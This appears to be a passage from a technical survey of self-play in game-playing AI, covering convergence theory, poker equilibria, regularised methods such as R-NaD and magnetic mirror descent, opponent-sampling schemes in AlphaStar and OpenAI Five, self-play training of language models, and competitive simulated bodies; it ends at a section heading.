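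The policies become correct from the end of the game backwards. If every move in a position ends the game, the best one doesn't depend on the opponent's policy, so the first best response finds it. One move earlier, the best choice depends only on the opponent's reply, which is now correct, so the next best response finds that too. In a game of at most n moves, the policies are therefore correct after about n rounds. The argument holds only if each best response is correct in every position, including those the current players never reach. Go programs visit a tiny share of positions and learn only approximate best responses, so the theorem doesn't rule out weaknesses in their play.

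Hidden information breaks this argument, as a simple poker situation shows. There is one chip in the pot. Player A holds a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and player B holds a middling hand. A always bets one chip with the strong hand and may bluff with the weak one, and B calls or folds. The best responses go round in a circle:

1. A never bluffs, so B does best by always folding.
2. B always folds, so A does best by bluffing with every weak hand.
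3. Half of A's bets are now bluffs. Calling wins 2 chips against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand, so B does best by always calling.
4. B always calls, so A does best by never bluffing.

In equilibrium, A bluffs with half of its weak hands, so one bet in three is a bluff, and B calls half the time. The value of betting a strong hand depends on how often A would bluff with a weak one, because that affects how often B calls. A program cannot solve the game by working backwards from the end, because B's best decision depends on what A does earlier with other cards.

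### Skill and cycles

Most real games have both a transitive part and a cyclic part. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between policies such as neural networks is the sum of two such parts. In the transitive part, each policy has a skill score, and the result between two policies is the difference between their scores. In the cyclic part, every policy's average result against all the others is zero, as in rock-paper-scissors.

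Suppose policy A beats B by 0.7 a game on average, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.1. Averaging each policy's results, including a zero against itself, gives scores of 0.2 for A and −0.1 for B and C. If skill alone decided the results, the differences between these scores would be the winning margins, so A would beat both B and C by 0.3, and B and C would be level. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4.

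In a purely transitive game, changing a policy changes only its own score, so any improvement against one opponent is the same improvement against all of them. Training against only the latest version of the policy would then be enough. In a purely cyclic game, beating the current opponent gives no information about general strength.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proposes a shape for this mixture, with skill as height and the amount of cycling among equally skilled policies as width. The games studied are wide at middle levels and narrow near the top, so the strongest policies have few cycles among them. In tic-tac-toe, for example, perfect players always draw with one another. Czarnecki and colleagues call games of this kind Games of Skill. They include chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota, but exclude many of the small games that game theorists usually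 study. They found that the cycles at middle levels can be extremely long, so a learner could spend a long time there beating its predecessors without becoming stronger.

The hypothesis helps explain why self-play has worked better in such games than one would expect from rock-paper-scissors. But it describes the set of possible policies and doesn't guarantee that training reaches the narrow part. Researchers have since found non-transitive results even among very strong Go programs.

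### Learning the average with a second network

Fictitious self-play makes Brown's method practical in games with many moves, using reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses and supervised learning, which trains a network to imitate recorded examples, to find the average. Heinrich and Silver built a neural version, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). Each player has two networks:

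- The best-response network learns action values by deep Q-learning from a store of recent games.
- The average network learns to predict which actions the player's own best responses have taken over the whole run.

Averaging past policies correctly means weighting each policy's action at a decision by how often that policy reaches it. Suppose two past policies have equal overall weight. One reaches a decision in every game and raises, while the other reaches it in one game in ten and folds. The average policy must raise there with probability 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, instead of 50%. Records of complete games produce the right weights automatically, because the policy that reaches the decision more often contributes more examples.

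The store of past actions must also represent the whole run equally. NFSP does this with reservoir sampling. Each new action replaces a random old one with a probability that falls over time, so every action ever recorded is equally likely to be in the store. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent actions, training diverged.

To learn a best response to the average, the players should play their average policies, but then they would produce no examples of best-response play for the average networks to learn from. NFSP therefore uses the best response in 10% of games and the average policy in the rest, so each player trains mostly against the opponent's average policy and occasionally against its newest best response.

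Heinrich and Silver tested NFSP on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Its exploitability fell to 0.06, a level that the exact version of the method, which works through the full game, typically reaches after about 1,000 iterations. Ordinary deep Q-learning in self-play remained highly exploitable, partly because it learns a deterministic policy. Its average policy over time also failed to approach an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver attributed this to the players always following their newest policies, which limited their data to a narrow range of situations.

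In two-player limit Texas hold'em, a much larger game, NFSP lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by 13.6 to 52.1 thousandths of a big blind (a fixed compulsory bet) per hand. For comparison, always folding would lose 750 thousandths per hand, and expert humans typically win 40 to 60 in online high-stakes games. NFSP came close to these programs without any of the human poker knowledge they used.

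### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Another approach changes the learning rule so that the last policy converges and no average is needed. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced, chooses each new policy to maximise

E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

The first term is the expected value of the policy's actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term penalises distance from a fixed reference policy ρ, the "magnet", which is often uniform random play. The third term penalises distance from the current policy π_t, so the step size η limits how far one update can go.

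In the version of the method for numerical parameters, applied to matching pennies with the magnet at x = y = 0, each step moves the players as before and then divides both x and y by 1 + αη. With α = 1, η = 0.025 and ε = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01/1.025², or about 0.96. After 300 steps the players are about 0.0003 from equilibrium, instead of 0.44 without the magnet. The proof of convergence requires the pull to be strong enough for the step size, with η no larger than α divided by the square of a constant that measures how sharply the payoffs change. Without the magnet (α = 0), this kind of update is known to cycle or diverge at any step size.

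The penalty for moving away from the reference strategy also changes where learning stops, usually shifting it away from the true equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues (2020) used a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 10 when both coins show tails. At equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 11/13, or about 0.85. With a uniform reference strategy and a penalty strength of 1, I calculate that learning stops where player 1 shows heads with probability of about 0.68 and player 2 with probability of about 0.90.

 

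The bias disappears if the penalty shrinks towards zero during training, or if the reference itself moves. Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which grew out of the work of Perolat and colleagues, moves the reference in three repeated steps:

1. Change the rewards. A player pays η · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) for each action a it takes, and receives the same amount for the opponent's actions. Here η is the strength of the penalty, not a step size. Playing an action more often than the reference does costs reward, and playing it less often earns some.
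2. Let both players learn in the changed game until they settle. The penalty guarantees that they will.
3. Make the resulting policies the new references and start again.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary matching pennies as its example, with η = 0.2 and initial reference policies that almost always show heads. The first row of results below comes from the paper, and the later rows follow from the same equations.

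| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each pair of policies that training settles on is an equilibrium only of its own modified game, but the sequence of pairs converges to the equilibrium of the original game. At that point the policy and the reference are the same, so the penalty is zero.

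Savcı (2026) also tested a running average of past policies as the reference in *GARIP*. A reference that lags too far behind pulls the policy back to outdated play. With typical settings and the same average lag, 10 of 40 training runs collapsed with a periodically replaced reference and none with a running average. Over the full range of settings, the two did about equally well. Savcı proved convergence only for policies that start near the equilibrium.

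### Stratego

Stratego is a hard test of these methods. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The opponent learns a piece's type only in battle. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the search methods that succeeded in poker require too much computation.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play with R-NaD and without search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and came third in its rankings. Its neural network gives every action some probability, which caused occasional blunders, so DeepNash also needed a step that removes very unlikely actions.

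*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the top-ranked players it met.

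The program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, and he earned money for each win or draw.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Estimated training cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Results against people | 42 of 50 on Gravon; 19–9 at the 2023 championship | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Niemeijer; 38–2 at the 2025 championship |

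DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs never played each other. Twenty games also can't measure exploitability, though a very strong player had three weeks to find a weakness.

Ataraxos trains by playing itself, with a penalty that pulls its policy towards random play and limits on the size of each update. Both start large and shrink together. If they shrink too slowly, the program stays weak. If the penalty shrinks too fast, the policy improves quickly at first but becomes nearly deterministic, which stops further learning and often makes it easy to exploit.

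The same problem arises during play. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out candidate moves with its own network acting for both sides. It then updates its policy once more, with a penalty for moving away from the network's policy. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share.

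### Do games with hidden information need special methods?

Many researchers had assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO would fail in these games. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO, like magnetic mirror descent, maximises expected reward, adds a bonus for randomness and limits the size of updates. They suspected that earlier comparisons had tuned PPO badly, particularly by using the small randomness bonus that suits single-agent problems.

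To test this, they wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games with millions of decision points each, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared seven methods, with 50 random settings for each method in each game and three runs per setting. They then ran the best five settings for each method in each game again with ten new random seeds, bringing the total to 7,000 runs.

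PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third policy gradient method did best, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. A method that trains best responses to equilibrium mixtures of earlier policies, and another that minimises regret at every decision, mostly did much worse.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of most methods, and that every run stopped after 10 million steps, when the methods still seemed to be improving. Their results suggest that a simple correction can work as well as the more elaborate ones, but don't show that unregularised self-play is safe, since all the successful methods had a larger randomness bonus than usual.

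Results in a larger game were similar. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained a network to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. It used plain policy gradient self-play with rewards only for winning and losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 and ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Similarly, the averaged weights in Ataraxos played as well as the latest weights or better, and varied less between runs. Averaging weights resembles taking the average iterate, but no theorem covers it, because averaging recent weights is different from averaging policies over a whole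 run.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Theorists have meanwhile made progress on proving that the last policy converges. This is well understood for matrix games, where players move once and simultaneously, if the players know their exact payoffs. "Optimistic" gradient methods step along twice the current gradient minus the previous one to anticipate the opponent's next change, and their last policies converge exponentially fast. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies the harder case where players must learn the payoffs from samples. It assumes that they see each other's actions, which is easy to arrange in self-play because one program can record both sides.

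Sokota and colleagues proved that magnetic mirror descent converges exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium in matrix games. In sequential games, their proof requires representing policies by the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first such guarantee for a policy gradient method in games with hidden information. Their result is best-iterate, meaning that some policy during training comes close to the regularised equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one.

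*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies two players who learn a zero-sum Markov game independently, each seeing only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. The total amount the players could gain by switching policies shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4) after t steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as much play. The best earlier result of the same kind had an exponent slightly worse than −1/9, so halving the gain took more than 500 times as much play.

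Zhang's method treats each state as a small matrix game whose payoffs include the estimated value of the states that follow. It keeps these estimates fixed until the players have visited every state, then changes them by at most a small amount, so each game stays stable long enough for the players to learn it. This is similar to freezing an opponent in self-play. A regulariser steadies the policies and weakens as the estimates improve.

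The proof assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other is bounded, whatever policies the players follow. Go and Stratego don't satisfy this condition, because players can avoid a particular position forever. The method also stores a separate policy for every state, which is impossible in games that large.

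## Which past opponents should an agent train against?

The guarantee for fictitious play applies to the average of all past policies, but most large self-play programs use only their newest network to play, so their designers have chosen training opponents largely by experiment.

Every rule for choosing opponents is a probability distribution over checkpoints. Suppose the pool holds checkpoints 1 to v, with v the newest, and let σ(j) be the probability that checkpoint j plays the next game. The main rules are:

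- Latest only: σ(v) = 1.
- Uniform over history: σ(j) = 1/v for every checkpoint.
- Recent window, written Uniform(δv, v): equal probability for every checkpoint from δv to v. With δ = 0 this is the uniform rule, and with δ = 1 it is latest only.
- Fixed mix: the newest checkpoint gets probability p, and the others share 1 − p equally.
- Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP): σ(j) depends on how often the learner beats checkpoint j.

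Take a pool of three checkpoints. The learner beats the oldest in 90% of games, the middle one in 20% and the newest in 50%. The rules divide its training games as follows:

| Rule | Oldest (wins 90%) | Middle (wins 20%) | Newest (wins 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Window, δ = 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Mix, 80% newest | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| PFSP, weight (1 − win rate)² | 1% | 71% | 28% |
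| PFSP, weight win rate × (1 − win rate) | 18% | 32% | 50% |

The middle checkpoint is one that the learner has forgotten how to beat, as happens in a cycle. Latest-only self-play never returns to it.

The uniform rule is also biased toward the earliest and weakest checkpoints, which play the most games because they stay in the pool longest. If a run adds one checkpoint per round and trains for 99 rounds, the first checkpoint is the opponent for about 5.2 rounds' worth of games, the fiftieth for 0.7 and the ninetieth for 0.1. The window, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Bansal and colleagues, removes the oldest checkpoints from the pool. Its width measurably affected the results of Bansal's simulated sumo matches.

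*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses the fixed mix to train game characters. The opponent distribution is "piecewise stationary", meaning it changes only when the pool does. Raising p puts more weight on the newest opponent and reduces variety. At p = 0.8, replacing the newest policy can still shift the learner's average result by about 1.6, compared with 2 under the latest-only rule, so the past opponents do more to prevent forgetting than to keep the problem stationary.

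### The hall of fame

The idea of keeping old champions as opponents came from competitive coevolution, in which programs evolve by mutation and selection and their scores depend on beating one another. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew described populations that lost the ability to beat earlier opponents because those opponents had died out. To prevent this, their "hall of fame" saved the best program of every generation and tested new programs against a sample of these as well as against the current population.

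Rosin and Belew also gave more credit for beating opponents that few others could beat. Each opponent was worth one point, split equally among the individuals that beat it, so if twenty did, each earned a twentieth of a point. PFSP applies a similar preference when choosing opponents.

### Weighting opponents by difficulty

PFSP comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced. They had found that uniform sampling wastes many games on players that the learner already beats almost every time. PFSP chooses opponent j with probability

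σ(j) = f(p_j) / Σ_k f(p_k)

where p_j is the learner's win rate against j and f is a weighting function. The default is f(p) = (1 − p)^m, where a larger exponent m concentrates the games on fewer opponents. With m = 2, win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. These add up to 0.90, so the shares are about 1%, 28% and 71%. With m = 1 they would be 7%, 36% and 57%.

An opponent that the learner always beats has weight zero and drops out of training until it starts winning again. The rule is most useful when a rare opponent exploits a weakness in the learner. Suppose the learner beats 99 checkpoints 95% of the time but wins only 10% of games against the hundredth. Under uniform sampling, the hundredth plays 1% of games, and learning to beat it as often as the others would raise the learner's average win rate by less than one percentage point. PFSP gives it about 77%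 of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as approximately maximizing worst-case performance, whereas uniform sampling aims to maximize average performance.

If the learner never beats an opponent, this weighting gives that opponent the highest possible weight, 1, and the learner spends its time losing games that give it little information. For such cases Vinyals and colleagues used f(p) = p(1 − p), which is zero when the learner always loses or always wins and largest when it wins half its games. The same product gave the share of useful comparisons in Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment.

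Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the result depends on the size of the learner's steps. Suppose the pool holds the three pure strategies, a draw counts as half a win, and the weight is (1 − p)². Against a learner that always plays rock, PFSP chooses paper 80% of the time and rock 20%, so the best response is scissors. If the learner switches entirely to scissors, it then faces mostly rock, so it moves to paper and then back to rock. It still cycles, but in the opposite direction from a learner that trains only against its latest version.

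A learner that takes small steps does better. If it plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, PFSP chooses a paper opponent in about 40% of games, rock in 33% and scissors in 27%. Rock then loses 0.13 a round on average, while paper and scissors each gain 0.06 to 0.07, so a small step moves the learner back towards equal probabilities. This works because the pool contains every relevant strategy, but no pool does in a large game.

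The rule is still in use. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight (1 − p)² to train simulated humanoid robots that play tag.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in April 2019, trained against a fixed mix of opponents. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the newest policy played itself in 80% of training games and past versions in the other 20%. The past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide range of opponents because a narrow strategy is enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

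The 20% did not go evenly to all past versions. Each past version i had a quality score q_i, and the program chose it with probability s_i proportional to e^(q_i). Whenever the current policy beat version i, the score changed to

q_i − η / (N · s_i)

where N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. A loss left the score alone. Because of the division by s_i, opponents that play often are not penalised for it. If the learner wins a fraction w of its games against version i, the expected drop per game against past versions is s_i · w · η/(N · s_i) = wη/N, whatever s_i is.

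With 100 past versions, the score of a version that always loses drops by one point in 10,000 such games, and the score of one that wins half the time drops by half a point. After 50,000 games the first is 2.5 points behind the second, so the program chooses it 8% as often. Scores never rise, so a version that becomes hard to beat again is chosen more often only as the other scores fall. PFSP reacts faster because it uses the current win rate.

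The program added the current policy to the pool every 10 iterations, with a score equal to the highest in the pool. Early in training, when the agent improved quickly, old versions soon had very low scores. Later, the sampled opponents came from a much longer stretch of training, which Berner and colleagues took as a sign that progress had slowed.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months. It beat the champions 2–0, and when OpenAI opened it to the public, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all. It played a simplified game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and fixed scripts handled some choices, such as which items to buy. The result is weak evidence for the 80/20 split in particular, because Berner and colleagues set many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

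### AlphaStar's league

A past version of the learner can only expose weaknesses that the learner's own history happens to reach. AlphaStar's designers added agents whose job was to look for other weaknesses. All agents started from a policy trained to imitate human games, and each periodically added a frozen copy of itself, called a player, to a shared pool, the league. There were twelve learners in total, covering the game's three playable races:

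| Learner | Opponents | Adds a player to the league | Returns to the human-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% current main agents; 50% PFSP over all past players; 15% PFSP over past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, with some games against their earlier versions if it wins under 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
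| League exploiter (6) | PFSP over all past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter is trained to find flaws in the current main agents. Its strategy does not have to be good in general, because its purpose is to force the main agents to fix those flaws. A league exploiter is trained to find a strategy that no player in the league can beat. Resetting the exploiters keeps them from gradually becoming copies of the main agents.

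Vinyals and colleagues compared rules for choosing opponents in a smaller setup, with one map, one race playing itself, and 10 billion steps of training. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over history | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
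| Latest only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Latest-only self-play learned much faster than either history-based rule, but it caused forgetting. Mixing in PFSP kept the speed and removed most of the forgetting. The difference in forgetting would not have been visible from the ratings alone, since the two best rules are only 21 points apart.

Exploiters then raised the rating further. Starting from the half-and-half mix at 1,540, adding main exploiters brought it to 1,693 and adding league exploiters as well brought it to 1,824. A second measure compares whole leagues by letting each choose its best mixture of players, which shows how exploitable a league is. It rose from 6% to 35% to 62%. (The Elo formula in the paper has e where the chess formula has 10, so a 200-point lead means winning about 62% of games, not 76%.)

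These gains required more computation, because every exploiter in a league is a separate learner. The test ratings that measured the gains also favour agents that had trained against exploiters, because the agents used to compute those ratings included early exploiters from the full league.

In the full run, each of the twelve learners used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players. Three quarters of the chips trained exploiters. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official ladder, while the policy trained only on human games ranked above 84%. The ladder opponents did not know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that such matches do not measure how exploitable the agents are under repeated play. An equilibrium mixture of all the players in the league put most of its weight on recent ones, which suggests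 that training was not cycling.

During training, AlphaStar's value estimates also used the opponent's observations, so its training was not decentralised. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a general scheme that covers most of these rules. They called it policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where an oracle is any procedure that finds a best response. PSRO treats whole policies as the moves of a larger game and repeats four steps:

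1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Pass the table to a solver, which assigns each policy a weight.
3. Freeze the pool and train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those weights, until it is close to a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

The pool usually starts with one policy that plays at random. The choice of solver determines which known method results:

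| Method | Weight on K finished policies | Weight on the policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | All on the newest | 0 |
| Independent learning, including self-play against the live network | 0 | 1 |
| Fictitious play | 1/K each | 0 |
| Double oracle | Equilibrium of the payoff table | 0 |
| OpenAI Five | 0.2, divided by quality score | 0.8 |

Lanctot and colleagues list the first four. OpenAI Five, the window and PFSP fit the same format, and PFSP needs only one row of the payoff table, the learner's own win rates. The large systems differ from PSRO in step 3. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar's main agents each kept improving one network, while PSRO trains each best response separately and ends with a weighted collection of policies.

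The double oracle, an older method that PSRO generalises, finds the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors quickly. Zhang and colleagues start with a pool that holds only rock, to which the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the solver puts all its weight on paper, and the next best response is scissors. With all three actions in the pool, the solver finds the equilibrium, which gives each action a probability of one third. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.10 after ten rounds.

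The double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it did here. In a version with 1,001 actions, each beating half of the others, it would need all 1,001. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium needs fewer strategies as games get longer.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a compromise between fictitious play, which ignores how good its past policies are, and training a best response to an equilibrium mixture. Such a best response gets no practice in situations that the mixture never reaches, so it may play badly against anyone who plays differently. The compromise gives every policy a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), where K is the number of finished policies and γ is the total amount of forced exploration. With γ = 0.1 and 19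 finished policies, each gets at least 0.5% of the games.

### Costs, and when to save a checkpoint

Filling a payoff table takes many games. A pool of 100 policies has 4,950 different pairings, so playing 1,000 games for each takes about five million games. The table has K^n entries for n players with K policies each, so a table for five players with ten policies each has 100,000 entries. To avoid this, Lanctot and colleagues also designed a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at once and estimates the weights during play, without storing a table.

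Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) takes less computation, since it needs only the learner's win rate against each opponent, but these rates change as the learner does. Playing 100 games between one learner and each of 900 players takes 90,000 games, and the results are soon out of date. AlphaStar dedicated extra machines to playing evaluation games.

Training exploiters takes even more computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's league with less computation, reported that one exploiter training period of the original length took more than ten days. Shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive within one period even after a reset, so the league design depends on having enough computation to make that possible.

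The timing of checkpoints also changes the effect of a sampling rule. Suppose the program in the three-checkpoint example had saved the newest policy ten times in nearly identical form. Under PFSP, each copy has a weight of 0.25, so together they get 79% of the games, and the share going to the opponent that beats the learner falls from 71% to 20%. An equilibrium solver avoids this problem because dividing a policy's weight among identical copies leaves the total unchanged.

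Most systems save copies of the agent on a schedule. Hogg and colleagues add a copy every 2,500 training epochs to a pool of 32, which drops its oldest member when full. The pool also keeps a scripted opponent that does nothing. The alternative is to save a copy only after measured progress. In their Formula 1 study, Fieni and colleagues use a threshold of 10 Elo points and leave at least 50 races between saves.

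A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of races, whereas a new champion in AlphaGo Zero had to win 55% of its games. With a common update size of 32 points, one win over an equal opponent adds 16 points, so an agent can easily pass this test by luck. The waiting period limits how many near-copies get in this way.

One of the four top-ranked agents in this study finished about 1,000 points ahead of the others. If a learner of its strength drew opponents evenly from the four, three quarters of its races would be against opponents it almost always beats. PFSP would avoid most of these races.

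### Fixed and evolving opponents for language models

Researchers have recently applied self-play to language models, partly because a game's result is a reward that needs no human judge. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. The latest version of a single model played both sides of each game. The researchers then tested whether its general reasoning had improved.

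They compared this with training against three fixed opponents: a random player and two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The model collapsed when trained against the random player. Against the two language models, it learned somewhat at first and then plateaued.

| Training step | Model trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play model: wins against itself 16 steps earlier |
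|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The rising win rate against Gemini could mean that the model was exploiting a static opponent, as Liu and colleagues conclude, or that it was really getting better. Similarly, a win rate near 50% against a recent copy could mean that self-play kept improving the model or that the model was cycling through the same strategies. The better evidence is that the models trained against fixed opponents gained less on reasoning tests than the self-play model. This result resembles that of the Go network that overfitted to the program Wally. The comparison did not include a pool of past versions, so it doesn't show whether self-play against only the latest version is the best choice for language models.

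Self-play raised the average score of the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. These scores don't show whether the model's poker became hard to exploit, and theory suggests that a model trained only against the latest version of itself may remain exploitable.

Stable training also required correcting for the first player's advantage in many games. Like AlphaGo's second training pass, the method subtracts an expected result, called the baseline, from the actual one. If the first player earns 0.2 on average and the second −0.2, a win should count 0.8 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so Liu and colleagues kept a separate running average for each game and role. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none,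 and its test scores fell.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from three games to 29 families of games with 336 variants, most of them written by a language model and checked automatically. The opponent was again a copy of the current policy. The learner played each variant too rarely for a separate running average to be reliable, so the baseline combined recent results with a prediction from the game's rules and size.

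The model first learned to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Its own self-play then raised the average to 64.9, so about seven eighths of the total gain came from imitation.

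## What has self-play taught simulated and real bodies?

Contests between bodies bring difficulties that board games lack. Wins are rare until the agents can stand and walk. Random moves can still finish a game of backgammon or Go and produce a winner, but two simulated humanoids that move their joints at random fall over and learn nothing about each other. The two sides also often have different tasks, such as kicking and goalkeeping, that may not be equally hard to learn.

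### Evolved creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that competed for a cube. They consisted of jointed blocks in a simulated world with gravity, friction and collisions, and evolution shaped both their bodies and the networks that drove their joints. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube. After eight simulated seconds, Sims measured each creature's distance d from it and scored the first one as

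f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

The second creature received 2 − f₁. With distances from the cube of 1 and 3, the scores were 1.5 and 0.5, so a creature could do well by reaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away from it.

Most runs had two species that competed only against each other. Every creature faced the best opponent from the previous generation, which resembles latest-only self-play. In some runs the lead switched between the species many times as each found counters to the other's strategy. In another, one species succeeded early and the other never found a counter. Some creatures covered the cube, some pushed the opponent away, and the best swept the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Most creatures behaved the same way whatever the opponent did.

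Sims warned that evolution would find and exploit any error in the simulated physics, such as a bug that created energy from nothing. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a video Sims has put online, includes outtakes in which creatures cheat in unexpected ways.

### Four contests

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, kept the bodies fixed and trained the controllers by reinforcement learning. They used a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17. A win earned 1,000 and a loss cost 1,000 in four contests:

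- Run to Goal: two agents start face to face, and each tries to reach a goal on the other's side first. If neither arrives, both lose 1,000.
- You Shall Not Pass: a blocker tries to stop a runner. A successful blocker earns its 1,000 only if it is still standing at the end.
- Sumo: each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring. A draw costs both agents 1,000.
- Kick and Defend: one agent takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. A successful keeper earns 500 extra for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet.

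Run to Goal and Sumo are not strictly zero-sum because they penalize draws. The penalty also removes one of the mediocre stable states that Pollack and Blair described, in which two players settle for draws and stop learning.

Training was decentralised. Agents learned by PPO from their own observations, and contests with unequal roles had a separate policy for each role. Bansal and colleagues reduced the noise in the learning signal by using very large batches of 409,600 steps per iteration rather than a centralised critic. They also estimated the value of actions from complete contests instead of short stretches, since the result comes only at the end.

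The agents learned skills that no reward term described. Ants used their legs to topple opponents. In Sumo, humanoids adopted a stable fighting stance and struck with their heads. One learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. A runner learned to duck under the blocker's raised arm. The kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the keeper. The agents' habits often differed between training runs.

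### Fading out the reward for walking

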